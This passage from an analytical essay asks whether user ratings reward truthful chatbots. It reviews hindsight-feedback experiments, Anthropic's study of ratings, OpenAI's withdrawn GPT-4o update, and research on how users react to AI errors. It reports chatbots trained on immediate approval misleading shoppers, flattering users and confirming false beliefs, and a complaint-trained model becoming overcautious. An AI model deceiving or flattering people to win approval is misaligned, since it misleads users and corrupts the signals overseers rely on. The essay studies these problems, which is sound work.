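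A car repair is a credence good, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer still worries about unnecessary or imaginary work after she has paid the bill.

AI answers fall into all of these categories:

| Answer | How a mistake comes to light | Main obstacle to a lower reward |
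|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | An error message appears, often within seconds | Few, if the user reports it in the same conversation |
| A recommended purchase | The product arrives and lacks a feature | The user may have rated the answer days earlier |
| A legal citation | A court or an opponent looks for the case | This may take months |
| A historical claim | The reader happens to find a better source | Most readers never do |
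| Advice to turn down a job | The user would have to see how the other job turned out | She can't |

The category depends on the mistake and the person checking, as well as the subject. A crash is easy to notice, but code that runs and stores passwords insecurely may look fine for years. A legal citation is a search good for a lawyer who can look it up in a database before filing, but closer to a credence good for her client.

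People are also more likely to discover mistakes that get them into visible trouble than mistakes that make them miss an opportunity. If the chatbot wrongly tells the tenant she can leave without a fee, she will find out when the bill arrives. If it wrongly tells another tenant that he has to stay, he may pay several more months' rent and never learn that he could have left. A chatbot trained on complaints would be penalized more for the first kind of mistake, so it could become too cautious, and the falling number of complaints would make it look more accurate.

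Competition between companies may not solve this, even though users can switch chatbots. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market in which customers can't assess a service before or after buying it, and found no equilibrium without fraud. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because a mechanic profits directly from an unnecessary repair, while an AI company usually gains nothing from a false historical claim beyond the approval it wins. But chatbot users share the customers' main weakness, because they can't reward the more accurate supplier if they don't know which one it is.

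Even a customer who knows something went wrong may not know whom to blame. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a simulated market in which four experts compete for four consumers over 16 rounds. In one version, consumers can't recognise an expert from one round to the next, so they can't avoid an expert who cheated them earlier. Chatbot users know which company they used, but someone who asked twenty questions and read several websites before signing a contract may not know which answer misled her.

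### Ratings collected after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge learns the outcome before giving feedback. Their main setting was a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, which has the same lead researchers, and again only the chatbot could see the product features. The customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chose one of three products or bought nothing. They also built versions for restaurants and online courses.

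A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two shops had served it better. In ordinary training, it judged them right after the conversation, once it had decided what to buy. In hindsight training, it first found out whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

The researchers also scored each purchase. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

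| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it.

The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

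| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regret rate | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

This strongly supports the reply that later discovery can remove the advantage of misleading answers. The misleading chatbot gained only 0.05 points in the first rating and lost about 1.1 in the second. If these averages are exact, the more truthful chatbot would get higher ratings overall once about 5% of shoppers rated the service after learning the outcome. However, each group had only about 100 people, so the true advantage in the first rating could be as large as 0.3 points, which would raise the required share to about 22%.

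Hindsight training also had some effect on truthfulness beyond shopping conversations, although the researchers trained the models only on those. On one set of questions about whether an answer contained invented information, Llama 3 8B was right 57% of the time before either kind of training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. On a second benchmark, its average accuracy on tests of hallucination was 44% before training, 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight. The model trained with hindsight also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

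#### What a simulation can reveal

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and could harm people. They mainly argue that a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations with a false claim, but it can't change a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said. The simulator doesn't have to be very capable. Even when they used the small model itself to simulate outcomes, the purchase score was 0.12, far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

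They also prove that a judge who sees more of the consequences can compare two chatbots more accurately. If later events count for less, the error in the comparison is at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of steps the judge sees, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and R is the difference between the best and worst outcome of a single step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the most that all future steps could contribute is 10. The possible error is 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

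The theorem addresses timing, but it assumes that the judge would recognise the consequences on seeing them. One of the paper's examples shows how this can fail. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only the $950 model as suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed the features of every product. This brought satisfaction closer to the purchase scores, but real shoppers rarely learn that much about products they did not buy.

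The outcomes were also easy to simulate, because the researchers had defined every product and the result depended mostly on whether a table listed a particular feature. Simulating what happens when the tenant gives notice would be harder, because that depends on the lease, the law and the landlord. If the simulator shared the chatbot's mistake about clause 14, it would predict that she left without paying, and the false answer would win approval even in hindsight. Although the chatbot can't influence the simulation, it can learn where the simulation is predictably wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long or complicated consequences will need better simulations.

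### How users rate answers they later regret

Ratings from real users also depend on whether a mistake becomes visible. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Users had rated each one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used an AI model to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or take over a personal decision. Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory in some of these conversations and wrote messages for the user to send to a partner in others.

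Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgement or used its script, often because they regretted it. One user said of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief.

This fits the distinction between experience goods and credence goods. A user soon learns from an angry reply that a message has damaged a relationship, but a false belief feels the same as a true one. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so a user who discovered her mistake a month later would still count as satisfied. Anthropic says in its account of the study that the people who leave ratings probably over-represent conversations that went very well or very badly. Only about one in 1,300 of the 1.5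 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

Companies also don't always base rewards on raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses and used it to choose among as many as 32 responses to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. This had little effect on the amount of sycophancy. The reward model therefore didn't favour sycophancy as strongly as users' ratings suggested it would, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

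A controlled trial can show whether advice helped, even when individual users can't tell. Sharma and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but saw no lasting improvement in well-being. No participant could have learned this from her own life, because she couldn't see how things would have gone without the advice, but the researchers could compare groups. A developer could do the same, though a difference between groups would not identify which answers were bad.

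### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a much larger test of later discovery of errors. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says it believes the new reward for users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The warning signs before release were weak. Most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

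The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that many users shared screenshots of fawning replies. Several journalists who wanted to write about the problem contacted the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

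Supporters of later discovery can fairly cite the speed of this correction. A fault that had got through training and testing lasted less than a week in a product with 500 million weekly users. The fault also led OpenAI to change its plans. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later post-mortem, it promised that problems such as deception and hallucination could block a release even when user tests looked good.

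The selection argument explains what happened before the correction. Approval had helped make the model more flattering, and approval from the trial group then persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI has not published the ratings from that weekend, so we don't know whether they fell. The company's staff chose to withdraw the model, and they could have done so on their own judgement even if average ratings had stayed high.

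Flattery was also unusually easy to discover. People could recognise it in a screenshot without knowing the subject, whereas a screenshot of a chatbot wrongly telling a tenant to give thirty days' notice would look like an ordinary answer. The change was easy to trace because it affected many conversations at once and followed a release on a known date. An occasional falsehood that earlier versions also told would have been much harder to notice.

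### Whether users who find errors leave

Companies could still have a strong incentive to make chatbots accurate if people left as soon as they caught one making mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people abandoned simpler algorithms after even minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers. In the paper's own experiment, 577 American adults reacted more mildly to mistakes by generative AI.

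Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to fail as often on their own tasks as it had in the ten attempts, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The additional errors therefore reduced bids by only six cents, compared with a 20-cent drop in what the chance would have been worth.

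The participants saw every failure and a summary of the results, so they could easily notice errors and trace them to the tool. The experiment therefore measures how people react when they know about almost every error and its source. But it involved small sums and a single session, and someone who has lost money because of a false answer might react more strongly.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of the chatbot users surveyed said that encountering invented information had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a large one. Many trusted the chatbot for some purposes but not for others, and some kept using it but more carefully. More careful use could favor truthful answers even if nobody leaves, because careful users check more claims.

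Some users blame themselves for a chatbot's errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified reactions to these errors and found that about 12% of reactions to factual mistakes attributed the error to the user's own input or behaviour, slightly more than the 9% that expressed distrust of the system. Reactions to invented information were stronger, with 18% expressing distrust and 15% an expected change in how the user would use the chatbot. A user who notices an error but wrongly blames the way she asked the question may not lower her rating.

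People who rely on chatbots every day may be especially forgiving. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes users who had experienced serious failures but explicitly rejected them as a reason to use AI less, because they felt that what it let them do outweighed the mistakes. The study covers people who had already made AI part of their lives, so it misses anyone who had given up after a bad experience. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. They may have learned to use it better, but their growing confidence gives little sign that discovering errors gradually makes people distrust a chatbot.

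Someone may be better off continuing to use a chatbot that saves her an hour a day, even if it misleads her once a month. Her continued use is evidence that the product is valuable overall, but it gives the company little reason to correct the particular mistake that misled her.

When users leave after discovering errors, average approval can rise. Suppose 10 users in 100 have discovered serious errors and now approve of 40% of answers, while the other 90 still approve of 80%. Average approval is 76%. If the 10 leave, it rises to 80%, although the answers are no more accurate. A company that tracks how many users return will notice the loss, but it will still have to find out which answers drove them away.
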